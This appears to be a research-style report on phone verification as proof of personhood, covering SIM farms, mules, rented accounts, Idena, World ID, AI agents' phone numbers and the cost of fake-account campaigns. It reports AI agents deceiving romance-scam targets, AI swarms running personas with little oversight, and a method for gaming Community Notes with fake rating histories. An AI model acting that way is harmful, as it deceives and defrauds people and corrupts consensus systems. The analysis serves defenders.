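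Maleki and colleagues show that a website can remove the saving from reusing a SIM by limiting the accounts per number. With 42-cent SIMs, a limit of three is enough, because each account then costs 14 cents, the same as a code. With 14-cent SIMs, the limit has to be one. They also warn against simply making numbers more expensive, because someone who needs one account pays the whole increase, while a farm spreads it over all the accounts on the SIM.

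Their calculation concerns accounts on a single service. A limit on one website does much less when a farm can use the same number to sell verification codes for hundreds of others. Suppose SIMs cost $5 and every site allows one account per number. A farm that sells codes for 100 sites from each SIM needs only 5 cents per sale on average to recover its cost. Buyers of codes for the most popular services may cover most of the $5, because the farm needs a fresh SIM for every account it sells there. A small dating site or online shop can't protect itself by copying those services' strict limit, since buyers of WhatsApp codes have already paid for the SIM.

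A code cost 14 cents in the Google study, and in 2024–25 the average price was 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 26 cents in the United States. The figures cover different services and countries, but more than a decade of better phone checks does not appear to have made codes expensive.

### The SIMCARTEL raids

On 10 October 2025, in an operation called SIMCARTEL, police in Latvia raided a network that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. They seized about 1,200 SIM boxes holding 40,000 active SIMs and took over two websites that sold the service. Customers had used the service to create over 49 million online accounts, according to the European police agency Europol, quoted in *SIMCARTEL operation* (Paganini, 2025).

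Dividing 49 million accounts by 40,000 SIMs gives 1,225 accounts per SIM, which is almost certainly too high. The Cambridge index covers some 500 platforms, so one number could not open that many accounts unless many sites allowed several per number. Officers also seized hundreds of thousands of inactive SIMs. If there were 300,000 of these and the farm had used them all, the average would fall to about 144. The farm had presumably thrown away other SIMs, which would lower the average further, but any seized SIMs it had never used would raise it.

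Even 144 accounts per SIM would seriously undermine a site that counts each phone number as one person. Investigators linked the network to about 3,200 fraud cases in Austria and Latvia, or one for every 15,000 accounts. Some cases may have involved several accounts, and many victims never report fraud, but the ratio suggests that police encounter only a small fraction of the accounts a farm produces.

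A month before SIMCARTEL, the US Secret Service made a larger seizure of active equipment when it disrupted a network around New York with more than 300 servers and 100,000 SIMs, according to CyberScoop's *Europol dismantles cybercrime network linked to $5.8M in financial losses*. The security firm Unit 221B counted at least 200 SIM boxes at dozens of American locations. These numbers don't show how many accounts came from the American equipment, since SIM farms also send texts and route calls.

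### The British ban

The United Kingdom has banned possessing or supplying a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. The ban is part of the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*. The government announced that offenders face an unlimited fine in England and Wales and a fine of £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The ban was due to start six months after the act became law, and on 3 November the fraud minister, Lord Hanson, said it was in force. The University of Cambridge says the UK was the first country in Europe to pass such a law, but dates the law to April 2025, a year too early.

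The law has to allow for people who own SIM farms for legitimate reasons. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, asked for views on legitimate uses in a 2023 consultation, described in its *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud*. A supplier can avoid liability by making adequate checks on the buyer, according to the ministry's *Measures Impacting on Business*.

Police had already found farms with the carriers' help. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports that the carrier identified suspected farms on its network and passed the information to investigators, who made eight arrests and recovered more than a million stolen card details. Carriers are well placed to spot farms because dozens of SIMs that never move and receive little except verification codes don't behave like customers' phones. The ban then lets police act on possession of the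 equipment without first proving a fraud.

The ban's weakness is that SIM farms can use British numbers from abroad. The SIMCARTEL network was based in Latvia and offered numbers from dozens of countries, and a British SIM can receive texts while roaming. The ban also covers devices, so it does not apply to someone who sells codes from virtual numbers.

Two other British measures help even less with fake accounts. In July the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, told carriers to limit the volume of texts from pay-as-you-go SIMs, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. The limit hampers scammers who send texts in bulk, but SIM farms that sell verification codes receive texts rather than send them. In October, according to Jackson (2026), *Ofcom fines Tismi £437,500 for failure to prevent misuse*, Ofcom fined the telecoms provider Tismi £437,500 for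 failing to stop scammers from misusing its numbers. Such fines give providers a reason to check who rents their numbers, though their effect depends on the regulator's ability to notice misuse.

The ban took effect only around the end of October 2026, so it is too early to judge it by convictions. The price index can be used sooner. If the price of British codes stays at around 10 cents through 2027 while prices in comparable countries do the same, the ban has not made British numbers noticeably harder to get.

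### What a cap on lines does

Some governments limit the number of lines one person can register. Uganda allows ten, and the Philippine police have proposed five. With a cap of k lines, if every line is in its user's own name and a site allows one account per number, nobody can have more than k accounts there, which is all Premise 4 requires.

Even with a cap of five lines per person, phone lines are a poor basis for counting votes. If 1,000 people take part in an online poll and 50 of them vote with all five of their lines while the rest vote once, those 50 people, 5% of the total, cast 250 of the 1,200 votes, or 21%.

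For a farm, the cap means finding more names. Opening 10,000 accounts on one site takes 10,000 numbers, and therefore 10,000/k people willing to lend their names, or that many false or stolen identities. The effect on price depends on how often the farm reuses each number. Let p be what it pays for the use of a name, s the price of a SIM and n the number of sites to which it sells each number. Then the average cost per account is:

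(p/k + s) / n

The table uses invented but plausible figures, $20 for a name and $1 for a SIM:

| Cap on lines per person | Names needed for 10,000 accounts on one site | Cost per account, each number used once | Cost per account, each number sold to 50 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | $3.00 | $0.06 |
| 5 | 2,000 | $5.00 | $0.10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $21.00 | $0.42 |

Lowering the cap from ten lines per person to one makes each account seven times more expensive, but selling every number to 50 sites then divides the cost per account by 50. The lower cap still exposes farms to a risk that the price does not capture, because recruiting 10,000 people instead of 1,000 creates far more chances of meeting an informer or leaving a trail.

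A cap of one would be hard to live with. Many households register everyone's phone in one person's name, and plenty of people need a work line. Whatever the number, a cap also depends on details that governments can easily get wrong:

- **Carriers.** A limit of five lines at each of three carriers is really a limit of fifteen. Only a shared register can enforce a national total.
- **Companies.** A business can need hundreds of lines, so a cap on individuals invites criminals to set up firms, which is why South Korea plans to limit companies too.
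- **Time.** A limit on lines held at once does not stop someone from cancelling five lines and opening five more. Repeated monthly, that yields 60 numbers a year, and 60 accounts on a site that never asks whether the old lines still exist.
- **Borders.** A Philippine cap does not restrict someone who buys SIMs in ten other countries. A website that accepts numbers from everywhere gets the protection of the laxest country on its list.

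The site could accept only numbers from countries with strict caps, but it still couldn't tell which of its accounts share an owner. None of the carrier queries that Elena Robles's marketplace used would show that two sellers with different numbers are the same subscriber.

South Korea's duplicate sign-up identifier does reveal when several lines belong to the same person, so each of the 50 people with five lines in the poll above would get one vote.

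## Real subscribers, other hands: mules, rented accounts and AI agents

Premise 5 is that the person on the carrier's file is the one acting. It is false when a customer opens a line in their own name and then lets someone or something else use it. This can happen without anyone forging a document, fooling a shop assistant or moving a number.

### Four sellers, one answer

Suppose four people have accounts on the furniture marketplace. Each account has a real person's name and a phone number more than a year old.

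Elena Robles fills in the form and writes her own listings. Daniel tells an AI agent on his phone to open the account, write the listings and answer buyers. Marta opens an account and rents it to a stranger, along with the SIM. Pavel has never heard of the marketplace. When he bought his phone, the shop assistant used his details to register a second line, and somebody else now has that SIM.

The marketplace sends the carrier its four queries about each seller and gets the same reassuring reply every time. Marta and Pavel do not hold the lines registered in their names, so premise 3 is false for them too. But handing over a SIM, unlike a SIM swap, leaves no trace in the carrier's records.

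The accounts differ in whether they are human-backed, with a real person who answers for them, and human-operated, with a person doing the acting.

| Account | Who acts | Human-backed? | Human-operated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena's | Elena | yes | yes |
| Daniel's | his AI agent | yes | no |
| Marta's | the stranger, or the stranger's software | in name only | perhaps, but not by Marta |
| Pavel's | whoever has the second SIM | no | perhaps, but not by Pavel |

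Premise 5 is true only of Elena. Most marketplaces could accept Daniel, but a dating site could not. Marta's account is a problem for almost any site, because she doesn't know what the stranger is selling and has no furniture to send.

### Who becomes a mule

Marta and Pavel are both mules, real people whose genuine phone line, bank account or online account someone else uses, with or without their knowledge. Singapore publishes some of the most detailed figures on mules.

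In July 2026 police there announced charges against 13 people aged 19 to 31. They had allegedly given a criminal syndicate SIMs registered in their own names for S$10 to S$30 each (roughly US$8 to US$23), according to AsiaOne's *13 individuals to be charged for providing fraudulently registered SIM cards* (2026). The syndicate told them to buy the SIMs in bulk from different shops and hand them to couriers. The 20 people arrested in the August operation were aged 16 to 33. They allegedly supplied 10 to 33 SIMs each, at S$10 to S$20 per SIM, according to AsiaOne's *20 people arrested, 42 under probe for fraudulently registering SIM cards* (2026). At those prices, nobody in the August group can have earned more than S$660.

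No check at the counter would have stopped them, since they used their real identities. To limit the damage each mule can do, Singapore has allowed each person to register at most ten postpaid SIMs across all carriers since 28 February 2026. Anyone who supplied 33 presumably registered most of them earlier or found a way round the limit.

These prices also give a better idea of what a SIM farm must pay for a real name. At S$10 to S$30 a line, ten lines cost S$100 to S$300, not counting the SIMs. Each line costs far more than a British verification code, which sells for 10 cents. But a farm that used each number to verify accounts on 50 sites would recover the mule's fee by charging 20 to 60 Singapore cents an account.

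British mules are young too. Of the mule cases Cifas members recorded in the first half of 2026, 57% involved people under 30 and 17% people under 21, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Banks may look harder at young customers, which would make mules as a whole seem younger than they are. Some recruits probably don't realise they are breaking the law, though money laundering carries up to 14 years in prison. FF News' *New Research Reveals 65% of UK Money Mules Are Under 30* cites a Cifas finding that 22% of British adults thought money muling was legal.

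In India, police have caught groups that supply bank accounts and SIMs together. Officers in Raigad, south of Mumbai, arrested six people, one of them 16, and seized 72 cash-machine cards and 52 SIMs (Assainar, 2026, *Raigad Cyber Fraud Bust*). Whoever rents a bank account presumably wants the SIM as well, because the bank sends its codes to that number. Tying accounts to registered lines then means the mule has to hand over the SIM with the account, but someone else still ends up using the account.

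Police in Nagpur found that more than 1 billion rupees had passed through 104 rented accounts, according to The Hitavada's *Mule account racket Rs 100 crore trail leads to global online fraud* (2026). That is an average of about 9.6 million rupees per account.

### What detection and penalties have achieved

Singapore punishes mules more severely than most countries do. Someone who knowingly provides a SIM for a crime in return for any gain faces a fine of up to S$10,000, up to three years in prison, or both. Since 30 December 2025, courts have also been able to order up to 12 strokes of the cane for mules who supply SIMs, payment accounts or login details for Singpass, the national digital identity.

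The authorities can also restrict mules' access to services. By 9 February 2026, four months after this scheme began, they had restricted 801 people who supplied SIMs and 550 who supplied bank accounts, with some people in both groups, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. These people may be unable to open new mobile lines or use digital banking and cash machines.

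The restrictions addressed only a fraction of the problem. In 2025 police disrupted more than 105,000 mobile lines linked to scams, over twice as many as in 2024. Supplying that many lines would have taken about 3,200 mules if each had provided 33, the highest number in the August case, or about 10,500 if each had provided ten. The true number may be lower because some of the lines came through shell companies. The Singapore Police Force says scammers kept getting SIMs this way despite stricter registration.

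Police in Singapore nevertheless recorded 27.6% fewer scam cases in 2025 than in 2024, and Chua (2026), in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, reports a further 14% fall in the first half of 2026 compared with the same period in 2025. Most of the 2025 drop came before the new penalties, since the restrictions began that October and caning at the end of December. The police also credit other measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to act against scammers on their platforms.

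The price of a mule's SIM is a more direct test, because syndicates would have to offer more if the penalties were deterring people. The July group allegedly received S$10 to S$30 a SIM and the August group S$10 to S$20, so there is no sign of a rise yet. But these are only two cases, and some of the deals may predate the new penalties.

Cifas recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in Britain in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. Part of the rise comes from better detection and a new category for reporting mules, and early 2025 was unusually quiet. The 69% rise implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025, and Cifas counted over 22,000 for the whole year. If both figures cover the same kind of case, there were more than 14,000 in the second half of 2025, slightly more than in the first half of 2026.

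Detection also has to be very fast. Westmore and Owen (2025) of the defence think tank RUSI examined the role of money mules in British fraud in *Following the Fraud*, a study funded by Lloyds Banking Group. Over half the money that enters mule accounts leaves within an hour, according to a summary of the analysis in Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*. A bank that identifies a mule the next morning can close the account, but most of the victims' money will already be gone.

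India's numbers are much larger. By December 2025 a national registry of suspects had flagged 2.467 million "Layer 1" mule accounts, the ones that receive money straight from victims, according to ThePrint. By mid-2026 the total was 3.208 million, NDTV reports, so banks and police were adding more than 3,000 a day. The government had also blocked over 1.575 million SIMs that police had reported. Separately, the telecoms ministry says it has disconnected more than 8.8 million suspicious connections (Press Information Bureau, *Digital Intelligence Platform Driving Decisive Action Against Telecom Frauds*, 2026).

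These totals are all cumulative, so they can only rise, and they measure how much muling the authorities detect, not how much occurs. They do establish that registered lines with working bank accounts are easy to obtain in bulk in a country that has made both depend on official identity. Some bank employees may have helped. In March 2026 the finance ministry told parliament that banks had taken disciplinary action, including dismissals, in an answer reproduced in TaxGuru's *Misuse of Mule Accounts for Diversion of Funds* (2026).

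### Accounts for sale

A mule can also hand over an online account and keep the SIM. The account has already passed its phone check, so the buyer doesn't need the line unless the site asks for another code.

Sellers advertise such accounts openly. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, followed a WhatsApp group that sold TikTok accounts "pre-heated" with earlier activity so buyers could start earning from them at once. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a market in old accounts and in accounts that have already passed an identity check. Old accounts are worth more because websites treat age as a sign of trustworthiness, which is also why carriers offer a tenure query.

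It is unclear how many of these accounts come from willing owners, because sellers also create and steal accounts. The number is especially hard to estimate for messaging accounts. Singapore's police disrupted 37,500 scam-related WhatsApp lines in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes lines that scammers rented, stole or opened themselves.

Some buyers are people who want to work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on platforms that pay people to help train AI models. A worker who buys one does the work personally, so even a perfect test for telling humans from bots would not correct the platform's mistake about who that worker is.

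Government credentials change hands in the same way. In 2025 Singapore's government technology agency supported police investigations that led to six arrests for illegal sales of Singpass accounts. South Korea's mobile ID protects well against impostors, but it can't stop an owner from unlocking the phone and handing it to someone else.

### Idena: paying people to prove they are human

Phone lines were never designed to prove personhood. The best evidence on whether a credential designed for that purpose is harder to rent out comes from Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019 that gave each verified human one account, one vote and a regular payment. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traced what happened to its accounts up to May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena and Berman owns some of its tokens, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

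Idena verified people without documents or biometrics:

1. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same moment, because one person can't be in two places at once.
2. Each had two minutes to solve six puzzles, which meant choosing the order in which a set of pictures told a story. Bots could not do this reliably at the time.
3. Each account that passed earned a reward. A fifth of it stayed locked, and withdrawing it destroyed the account's verified status.

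The locked money made buying an account risky, because the seller still knew the secret key that controlled it and could withdraw the money right after the sale, leaving the buyer with nothing.

This worked against sales but not against rental. Operators recruited people to log in and solve the puzzles, but kept control of the keys. Some gave participants altered software that hid the key. The median reward was $14 a round for perhaps 15 minutes' work. The median hourly wage was about $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where Ohlhaver and colleagues confirmed the practice. An operator could have paid a Russian participant $3 a round, more than the median hourly wage, and kept $11. One operator admitted recruiting more than 500 people, and another had over 1,400 paid accounts.

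In March 2021 Idena tried to bring the practice into the open by letting accounts join a declared pool. This also made rental cheaper, because until then each account had needed its own continuously running program, called a node, to collect its full rewards. An operator with a accounts had earned

a × (reward − participant's cost − node's cost)

and now earned

a × (reward − participant's cost) − node's cost.

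If each account earns a $14 reward per round, the operator pays the participant $3, and a node costs $2 (an invented figure), an operator with 100 accounts makes $900 a round with a separate node for each account and $1,098 with one node for all of them. Someone running a single account gains nothing from sharing a node. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts that people ran on their own fell from 62% to 27%.

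Each pool counted as one node with one vote, so accounts in a pool lost their individual votes. As a result, money and votes had moved in opposite directions by 7 May 2022. The middle row of the table is the total minus the other two rows.

| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In a pool of up to 15 | 12% | 12% | 9% |
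| In a larger pool | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

The rule protected the votes mainly because the operators preferred money to votes. They could have regained the votes by withdrawing their accounts from the pools and waiting three rounds, but none seem to have tried. They might have done so in a network whose votes were worth buying.

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. All showed signs that the operator controlled the members' keys, such as many accounts making transfers at the same moment. Using financial links, the researchers grouped the pools under 23 operators. These operators made up less than 0.6% of the network's independent participants but controlled at least 40% of its accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards.

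Blockchain records show who controlled the accounts, but not what the participants had agreed to. Some may have knowingly paid a manager to handle the technical work. The study argues that this was rare, because honest managers would have advertised and dissatisfied customers would have complained, and it found almost no sign of either. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. By contrast, an Egyptian operator shared pictures of children taking part. It is unclear whether anybody paid them or whether they thought they were playing a game.

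Idena's experience also weakens the case for the periodic re-checks that Adler and colleagues propose for personhood credentials. Idena re-checked all participants every one to three weeks, and the operators paid the same people to come back. Re-checks work against theft because a thief can't produce the original owner, but someone who employs mules can.

### Resold iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that scans people's irises to give each person one credential, called a World ID. In 2023, shortly before its token launched, the company acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which someone had induced people to sign up and have the verified ID sent to someone else's app, according to The Block. A Chinese news site had reported that buyers in China, where people could not yet sign up, were paying as little as $30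 for scans from Cambodia and Africa.

The company's figure covers only cases it noticed before the launch. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that the crypto investigator ZachXBT has since accused the project of creating a black market in verified accounts.

If $30 was a typical price, a credential built on iris scans and cryptography sold for only slightly more than a SIM from a Singaporean mule. Its one large advantage is that each person can sell it only once. Like a cap of one line per person, that limit makes mass rental slower and more conspicuous, but it doesn't reveal which accounts are rented.

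### Phone numbers for AI agents

Daniel's agent can use his number because it runs on his phone. Other agents run on remote servers without a phone, and companies have begun selling phones for them to use.

Dosunmu, in *The Complete Guide to Phone Verification for AI Agents in 2026*, advertises a service called AgentSIM. Its numbers belong to real SIMs on the AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon networks, so they don't look like the virtual numbers that many sites refuse. The seller claims success rates of 98% to 100%. Ten sessions are free each month, and others cost $0.99 each, almost four times the American average of 26 cents for an ordinary SMS verification.

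Like the sellers of verification codes, such a service probably has honest customers. But it breaks the link between the account and anyone who could answer for it. The subscriber is presumably the company that took out the SIMs, and the carrier has no record of the agent's owner. When the session ends, the number returns to the vendor's stock. If the agent later cheats a buyer, the marketplace can trace the number only to the vendor or to the vendor's next customer. Daniel's account is human-backed because the number is his, but an identical agent's account with a rented number is human-backed only if the vendor knows who its customers are and will identify them.

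Here the carrier's records can help more than its confirmation of the line. A match query would probably show that the name the agent typed in differs from the one on record, and a tenure query may show that the line is a business one. A site doesn't get this information if it only sends a code.

### Binding an agent to a person

A cleaner arrangement would give the agent its own permission, so that a site could see that it was dealing with an agent and whom the agent acted for. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how blockchain developers are trying to do this. In its model, a permission rule allows or denies each action based on the agent, the action and the current state.

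Suppose Daniel lets his agent sell furniture for up to €300 an item until 31 December. The rule would produce these results:

- On 10 December the agent accepts €250 for a table: allow.
- On 11 December it accepts €450 for a wardrobe: deny, because the price is above the limit.
- On 3 January it accepts €100 for a chair: deny, because the permission has expired.

This is safer for Daniel than giving the agent full control of his phone, where it could do anything he could. It also shows the marketplace which promises he has authorised. But little of the technology is settled. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents were final when Xia and colleagues wrote their review.

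Many of these standards identify the agent without identifying a person. One provides registers of agents' identities and reputations, and another lets agents register themselves. A marketplace could then recognise an agent it had dealt with before, but one person could register thousands of them. To limit accounts per person, the marketplace would have to link each agent to a person it had already counted.

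World wants to provide that link. It says in its white paper that proof of personhood would allow agents to be "recognized to act on a human's behalf" instead of being blocked as bots, according to Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*. The same article describes a rival approach from identity specialist Phil Windley, who thinks the foundation should be a state-endorsed digital identity, with ways to delegate authority and revoke it. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, reports that World began offering banks an identity product in October but did not name any bank that had started using it.

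Either link would make it possible to count agents by owner. The marketplace would notice 1,000 agents linked to Marta, but not a single agent that was linked to her and belonged to the stranger, because she can approve his agent as easily as she handed over her SIM. Binding therefore lets Daniel be honest about using an agent, but it doesn't stop the stranger from using Marta's identity with her consent.

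### When is a responsible person enough?

Defenders of carrier checks can reply that premise 5 is too strict. A shop rarely cares who typed an order as long as the bill is paid. If every account can be traced to a named person whom a court can punish or a site can exclude, that person has a reason to control whoever or whatever uses the account, whether an agent, an employee or a child.

The reply works well for Daniel. He has one account, wants to keep it, and lives where the buyer can take him to court. If his agent lies about a table, he bears the loss, and he will probably supervise it better or stop using it. The marketplace gets what it needs without knowing the agent exists.

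Deterrence works less well for Marta, even though the penalties are severe enough on paper. If a syndicate offers a Singaporean S$200 for ten SIMs, the maximum fine of S$10,000 means the deal loses money on average once the chance of paying that fine exceeds 2%. The risk of prison or caning makes it worse. Someone who weighed this up would usually refuse. But a 16-year-old may never have heard of the law, and many British adults think muling is legal. Others may know the law and assume that the police won't pursue them.

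Excluding a mule from a site has even less effect. If the marketplace bans by phone number, a mule with ten lines can still use the other nine. An identifier like South Korea's would make the ban apply to the whole person, but Marta never wanted to sell furniture, so she would lose nothing she values. The stranger can rent another person's account for a few dollars. Singapore's restrictions are better targeted because they take away things a mule does want, such as a bank card and a new phone contract. But they work only if one government can instruct every bank and carrier the mule might turn to.

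That power stops at the border. The Cambodians who reportedly sold their iris scans were out of reach of any website whose Chinese users misused the scans, and the Raigad suspects had allegedly sent some of the proceeds abroad in cryptocurrency. A site that accepts numbers from every country may have the name of a mule in a country where nobody will investigate, while the person who rented the account is in a third country and unidentified.

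Sometimes there is also no offence to punish. If 1,000 rented accounts each give one polite answer to an opinion poll, nobody will complain, and the organisers will have no reason to look up the names. On a dating site, the harm is that the member is talking to a machine, and a refund from the account's registered owner doesn't undo that. Both the poll and the dating site need a human to be using the account, and having someone to hold responsible for it is a poor substitute.

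Holding the named person responsible harms Pavel most. If the stranger using the second SIM in his name defrauds a buyer, the marketplace will ban Pavel and the police may question him, though all he did was buy a phone. Singapore now runs a service where people can look up the postpaid SIMs registered in their names. Someone in Pavel's position could use it to find the extra line and report it, but only if they thought to check.

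## What cheap AI does to the cost of an attack

Code sellers, SIM farms and mules all charge, so attackers have to pay for thousands of fake accounts. A phone check protects a website if those accounts cost more than they bring in. Cheap AI has cut the cost of running an account to almost nothing, but SIMs are no cheaper than before.

### The cost of a working account

An attacker pays for a phone line, or just for the one code that verifies it. Registration adds whatever else the sign-up page demands, such as an email address, a solved CAPTCHA or a photo of an ID card. Running the account means writing its posts and answering its messages. The attacker also has to replace accounts that the site bans, which the formula handles by dividing by the share that survive:

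cost per working account = (line + registration + running) / share that survive

The attack is profitable when the average surviving account earns more than this cost. The formula includes the full running cost of banned accounts, so it overstates the total when a site bans accounts early.

### Codes for 10,000 accounts

At the average asking prices in the Cambridge index, codes for 10,000 accounts cost about $1,000 in the United Kingdom, $2,600 in the United States and $49,300 in Japan. Those totals assume that every code works, but in the University of Cambridge team's test on US Facebook accounts, 21% of codes from one large seller worked, compared with over 90% from another.

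Suppose that sellers keep the money when a code fails. An attacker then needs about 11,100 codes from the better seller to open 10,000 accounts, and about 47,600 from the worse one:

| Country | Every code works | 90% work | 21% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $1,000 | $1,100 | $4,800 |
| United States | $2,600 | $2,900 | $12,400 |
| Japan | $49,300 | $54,800 | $234,800 |

The team measured those success rates only for American Facebook accounts, so the British and Japanese rows are illustrations. If a seller refunds failed codes, the first column applies, and the attacker loses only time when a code fails. An attacker who has tried both sellers will also stop using the worse one, so a website should plan for the 90% column.

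### Writing the posts

Suppose each account posts ten times a day for 30 days, or 300 times. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the cost of a post from the wages and quotas that journalists had reported at Russian influence operations. A post cost about 44 cents on average when a person wrote it (range 6 cents to $1.91) and about one cent when a language model did.

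*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. If it has fallen fivefold a year for three years, a post that cost one cent in 2023 now costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

The next table combines these figures with the other terms. It uses American codes that work 90% of the time and cost 29 cents per success. An email address and a CAPTCHA add 0.6 cents, as in the Google study from 2014. Half the accounts survive, which matches X's removal rate over four weeks in the NATO-accredited centre's test. For example, the last row is (0.29 + 0.006 + 0.024) / 0.5 = $0.64.

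| Who writes the posts | Running cost per account | Cost per working account | 10,000 working accounts | Line's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $132 | $265 | $2.6 million | 0.2% |
| A model at 2023 prices | $3 | $6.59 | $66,000 | 9% |
| A model at estimated 2026 prices | $0.02 | $0.64 | $6,400 | 91% |

When people wrote the posts, doubling the price of a phone verification code would have raised the cost of an attack by about 0.2%. Now that AI writes them, it would nearly double the cost, because phone checks have become the main expense. The whole campaign costs about 400 times less than it used to.

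The top row overstates actual spending, because people who ran fake accounts by hand copied and pasted a lot. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments, or roughly 5 cents each. At that price, 300 comments would cost about $15.

The bottom row applies only if nobody reads the posts before they go out. Musser expected most campaigns to keep a human reviewer, who might work two to ten times faster than a writer. Even if every draft were usable, the review would cost $13 to $66 per account, and the phone line would again be a minor expense.

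It is unclear how many operators already do without reviewers. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe "swarms" of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. They think one operator could run thousands of personas. That scale is plausible, since researchers have found a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) cautions that although the components exist, nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

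### Passing as human in conversation

Private conversation used to take more labour than public posting. *Tailored Truths* (2025) reports that a 15-minute debate with an AI cost less than half a cent. Workers in a Myanmar scam compound reportedly received $2.13 an hour. At that rate, 15 minutes of their time cost 53 cents, 119 times as much.

AI may make an attacker's conversations more effective as well as cheaper. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, both presented as human, though one was an AI agent. The participants trusted the AI more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The study is small, and agreeing to a request in an experiment is very different from sending someone your savings.

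Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance scams, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only contacted targets and won their trust, which is the work the AI agent did well. Software could replace most of these workers, but the compounds would still have to buy identities to set up profiles, at $70 to $100 each, roughly 300 times the price of an American code.

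### What stays expensive

AI can fake the selfies that some sites ask for at registration, as Adler and colleagues note, but a SIM farm's operator still has to buy each SIM and connect it to a network.

AI agents can recruit people, but they still have to find a willing person for every account they use. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace where AI agents offer people money for tasks. Five of the offers were for manipulating social media, with workers using their own accounts. A site's bot detection doesn't help here because a human is at the keyboard. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as instructed, sent a screenshot, and never got paid.

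Legal risk also belongs in the formula. If an operator faces a 10% chance of a $50,000 penalty, the expected loss is $5,000, or 50 cents for each of 10,000 accounts. That would have been trivial next to the old cost of $265 an account, but it is nearly as much as the new total of 64 cents. The risk may shrink somewhat as AI replaces staff, because police would have no crowded compound to raid, though they could still find the racks of SIM boxes.

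Getting people's attention also costs money. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements to get 55 people to talk to a political chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about 5 cents in AI, so making the AI free would save hardly anything. Fake accounts can find an audience without advertisements, but not automatically. Schroeder and colleagues point out that 1% of users saw 70% of the posts from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, and that the posts had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

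### Ten phone lines and one fact-check

X's Community Notes illustrates these costs on a site that already requires a phone number from a trusted carrier. Users write notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attack on the core of this system. Each fake account first rates existing notes in a way that makes it look left-wing, right-wing or somewhere in between. Then all the accounts praise the same note, and the algorithm scores it as if it had support from across the political spectrum. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores needed fewer than ten such ratings to cross the threshold.

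Their estimate for one note is $30.50. Ten prepaid lines at $3 a month account for $30, and ten ratings at 5 cents of human labour each account for the other 50 cents. This leaves out the ratings that build the accounts' false histories. In the simulation each account rated 100 notes, so ten accounts would need 1,000 ratings, or $50 of human labour. Rating by hand would therefore cost more than the lines, while automating the ratings would make the lines almost the whole cost.

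Selvam and colleagues object that stricter carrier checks would also keep out honest contributors, so they prefer to increase the number of accounts an attack needs. If the score depended on a random 1% of users, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts to get enough of them into the sample, and the cost would rise to about $3,000. X has introduced a version of this, which compares a note's overall score with its score among raters whom X asked to rate it. Several people who work on Community Notes co-wrote the paper. The estimate leaves out X's other defences, such as detecting accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together.

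### When most sign-ups are automated

Cheaper accounts also change what it means when someone passes a phone check. Suppose a website receives 10,000 sign-up attempts, and its check passes 95% of real people and 21% of bots, the success rate of the worse seller in the Cambridge test. The share of humans among those who pass depends heavily on who was trying:

| Attempts | People who pass | Bots that pass | Humans among those who pass |
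|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 people, 1,000 bots | 8,550 | 210 | 98% |
| 6,900 people, 3,100 bots | 6,555 | 651 | 91% |
| 1,000 people, 9,000 bots | 950 | 1,890 | 33% |

The check is equally good in all three rows. In the last row it stops nearly four out of five bots, but two thirds of the accounts it approves are still bots. If the bots used the better seller and passed 90% of the time, 8,100 would get through, and humans would make up about 10% of approved accounts, almost the same share as before the check. For an approved account to have a 90% chance of being human, the check would have to let through no more than about 1.2% of bots.

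The middle row is based on an estimate from the data quality firm Research Defender, which considers 31% of raw survey responses fraudulent (quoted in Westwood, 2025, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*). That figure covers every kind of fraud, so the share from bots is probably lower. Nobody has a comparable figure for sign-ups across the web.

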